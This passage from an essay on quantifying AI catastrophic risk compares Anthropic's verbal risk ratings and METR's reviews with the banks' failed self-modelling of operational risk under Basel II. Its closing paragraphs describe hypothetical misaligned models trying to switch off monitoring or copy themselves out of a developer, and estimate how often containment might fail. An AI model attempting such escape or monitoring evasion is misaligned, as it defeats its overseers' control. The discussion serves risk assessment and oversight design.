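Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed safety arguments that any AI company has released. It divides the risk from misaligned models into several kinds and assesses roughly how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm would follow, and whether the company's defences would stop the harm. It gives these assessments in words, rating "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", for example, as "very unlikely" and judging that Anthropic's defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

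Verbal ratings can't be multiplied to give an overall risk, and readers who convert them to numbers can get very different results. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that such misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the defences catch it, the chance that it exists and gets past them is 0.4%. If the two terms mean 5% and 50%, the chance is 2.5%, about six times as high. The verbal scale also makes changes hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

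Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

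A judgement of this kind will not stay valid for long, because it depends on models remaining too weak to do much damage. In wind-code terms, METR accepted that the load was small but doubted the building's strength.

METR had deeper access when it reviewed the section on AI systems that automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two organisations with much of the same private evidence could reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. A numerical threshold might not have ended the disagreement, but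 it would have shown whether they disagreed about the measurement or about the threshold.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so the industry's call for outside auditors is premature. Cotra would start by publishing much more of the evidence, so that outside scientists don't have to trust an evaluator's verdict. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell what would justify returning to full speed.

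The procedure in this section would help with that problem even if its numbers were poor. Anyone who thinks 1,600 queries is too few or far too many can point to the step they reject, such as the 1% limit, the slope of the line, or the margin of 1.7. An auditor can rerun the calculation, and a regulator can ask for a larger margin where a failure would hurt more people.

### When banks estimated their own tails

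Banking shows what can go wrong when companies estimate their own margins. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. These include capital for operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, mistakes, failed computer systems and outside events. The second set of rules, Basel II, introduced the Advanced Measurement Approach in 2006, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. This approach let a bank use its own model to calculate its capital for operational risk.

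Under this Basel II approach, a bank had to hold enough capital to cover its operational losses in all but one year in 1,000. It needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach, along with outside data and scenarios written by experts. Going from five years to 1,000 is an extrapolation ratio of 200, compared with at most 47 for the 700-year gust, and wind speeds have a much thinner tail than operational losses.

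An invented bank shows how unstable such an estimate can be. Say it has ten losses a year above $100,000, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution. In five years it collects 50 losses, from which it estimates a tail shape parameter of 0.8. The loss that it should expect once in 1,000 years is the one that a single loss in 10,000 exceeds:

$100,000 × 10,000^0.8 = $158 million

The standard error of the shape is 0.8/√50, or 0.11. The 1,000-year loss is $20 million if the shape is two standard errors below its estimate, and $1.3 billion if it is two above. All of these figures are compatible with the same 50 losses, even if the Pareto distribution is exactly right.

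One more loss can also change the estimate. If a fraud then costs the bank $10 million, a fairly ordinary loss that it should expect about once in 32 years under its own model, the estimated shape rises to 0.87 and the 1,000-year loss doubles to $315 million. The bank would then need another $157 million of capital, while a competitor with the same business and no such fraud would need no more than before.

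In March 2016, the Committee proposed to scrap the approach. Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* quotes the Committee's objections to the "inherent complexity" of the approach and to a "lack of comparability" between the banks' many different models, which the Committee said had "eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios". These ratios compare a bank's capital with the riskiness of its business, and they are no longer useful if two similar banks can report very different figures by choosing different models.

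JD Supra describes the replacement, the Standardised Measurement Approach, as "not based on any modelling". It combines a measure of the bank's size, taken from its financial statements, with its record of past losses. ORX, an association of financial firms that pools data on operational losses, says the final version came in December 2017 as part of Basel III. Each country may decide how much past losses count.

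Many practitioners were unhappy. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*, in the trade magazine *Risk*, conceded that the old approach had "well-documented problems" but reported their view that evidence did not support the Committee's "tantrum-like reaction". Some critics argued that regulators should have standardised the models instead of abolishing them, and that the simple formula was insensitive to risk and had its own instabilities. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks planned to keep using the models for Pillar 2, a separate part of the rules under which supervisors look at each bank's own view of its risks.

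An AI developer that forecasts its own worst failures would be in much the same position as the banks. It would write the evaluation queries, choose the risk score, decide how many points to fit and know roughly what result it needed. A builder can't make choices like these, because everybody uses the same wind maps. An AI standard would therefore have to fix the method in advance, and preferably have someone else supply the queries. A prescribed method may suit some models badly, but it would make the results comparable, unlike the banks' figures.

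Unlike a bank, which can't wait 1,000 years to check its estimate, a developer who forecasts from 1,000 queries to 100,000 can run the other 99,000 and compare the result with the forecast. Regular checks would produce the record of shortfalls needed to set a proper margin, and would expose a developer whose forecasts were always too low. But they can't cover the largest deployments, which matter most.

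Regulators could also copy the Basel standardised approach, which replaced banks' own models of operational risk. A similar rule for AI, with no tail model, might require stronger safeguards as the number of queries grows, and stronger ones again after each serious incident. It would be crude and would react to disasters more than prevent them, but nobody could weaken it by adjusting a shape parameter. Developers could still use forecasts internally to decide where to test next, as banks kept their models for Pillar 2, the supervisory review of their capital.

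Under either arrangement, the figures can seem more precise than they are if they are quoted without their error ranges. "About 1,600 queries" sounds like a measurement, but other defensible choices in the example give anything from 26 to 51,000. Developers may also optimize for a published limit at the expense of usefulness. For example, Schwarzer and Niekum's models that answered in asterisks had excellent risk scores but were useless.

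### Harm that can happen only once

Even with better data, a return period would assume that the event can happen again. If people permanently lost control of AI, or if an engineered disease killed most of them, there would be no second event, so a return period of 10,000 years wouldn't describe an average gap that anyone could observe.

Each building can collapse only once, but there are millions of buildings, so engineers can compare the predicted number of failures with the actual number, investigate each collapse and correct the next edition of the code. Owners can insure their buildings because other owners' premiums will cover the loss. None of this works for a catastrophe that affects everyone. The record beforehand never includes such a catastrophe, whatever the true risk, and if one killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise the code.

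The objection applies less to the exceedance probability than to the return period. A deployment can still be given a probability of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and 1 in 100 is plainly worse than 1 in a million. But the number is then a measure of someone's belief, and no run of outcomes can show that it was wrong. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk of losing control, even over a few months, because nobody knows whether self-improving AI systems will suddenly become able to overpower a state.

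The tolerated chance for each model would also have to be far smaller than for a building, because the chances add up across developers and versions. Suppose society accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a catastrophe over a century, and five developers each released two models a year. That makes 1,000 models over the century, so each could carry a chance of at most 1 in 10 million. Forecasts are often wrong by a factor of 50 even at far higher probabilities, so they can't establish that a model meets this limit.

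One response is to stop setting tolerances for these harms and forbid whatever could cause them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable in themselves rather than as something to manage. A prohibition doesn't require a tail estimate, but it still needs a test for what it covers. It also gives up the benefits of the forbidden systems, and that loss may be large if they would mostly have done good.

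Another response is to apply return periods to the events that would precede a severe failure. Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. For reversible threats, it argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts, but only a 20% chance of catching a model that needs just one.

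Attempts to escape from a test environment or switch off monitoring recur and can be counted, so they can have return periods. The attempts would correspond to gusts, and the containment around the model to the building. If an agent tries to copy itself out of the company once every 10 million agent-hours, and containment fails against 1 attempt in 1,000, an escape has a return period of 10 billion agent-hours. The attempt rate could come from monitoring records. The failure rate would have to come from staged attempts, and a more capable model might get through far more often than the models tested.
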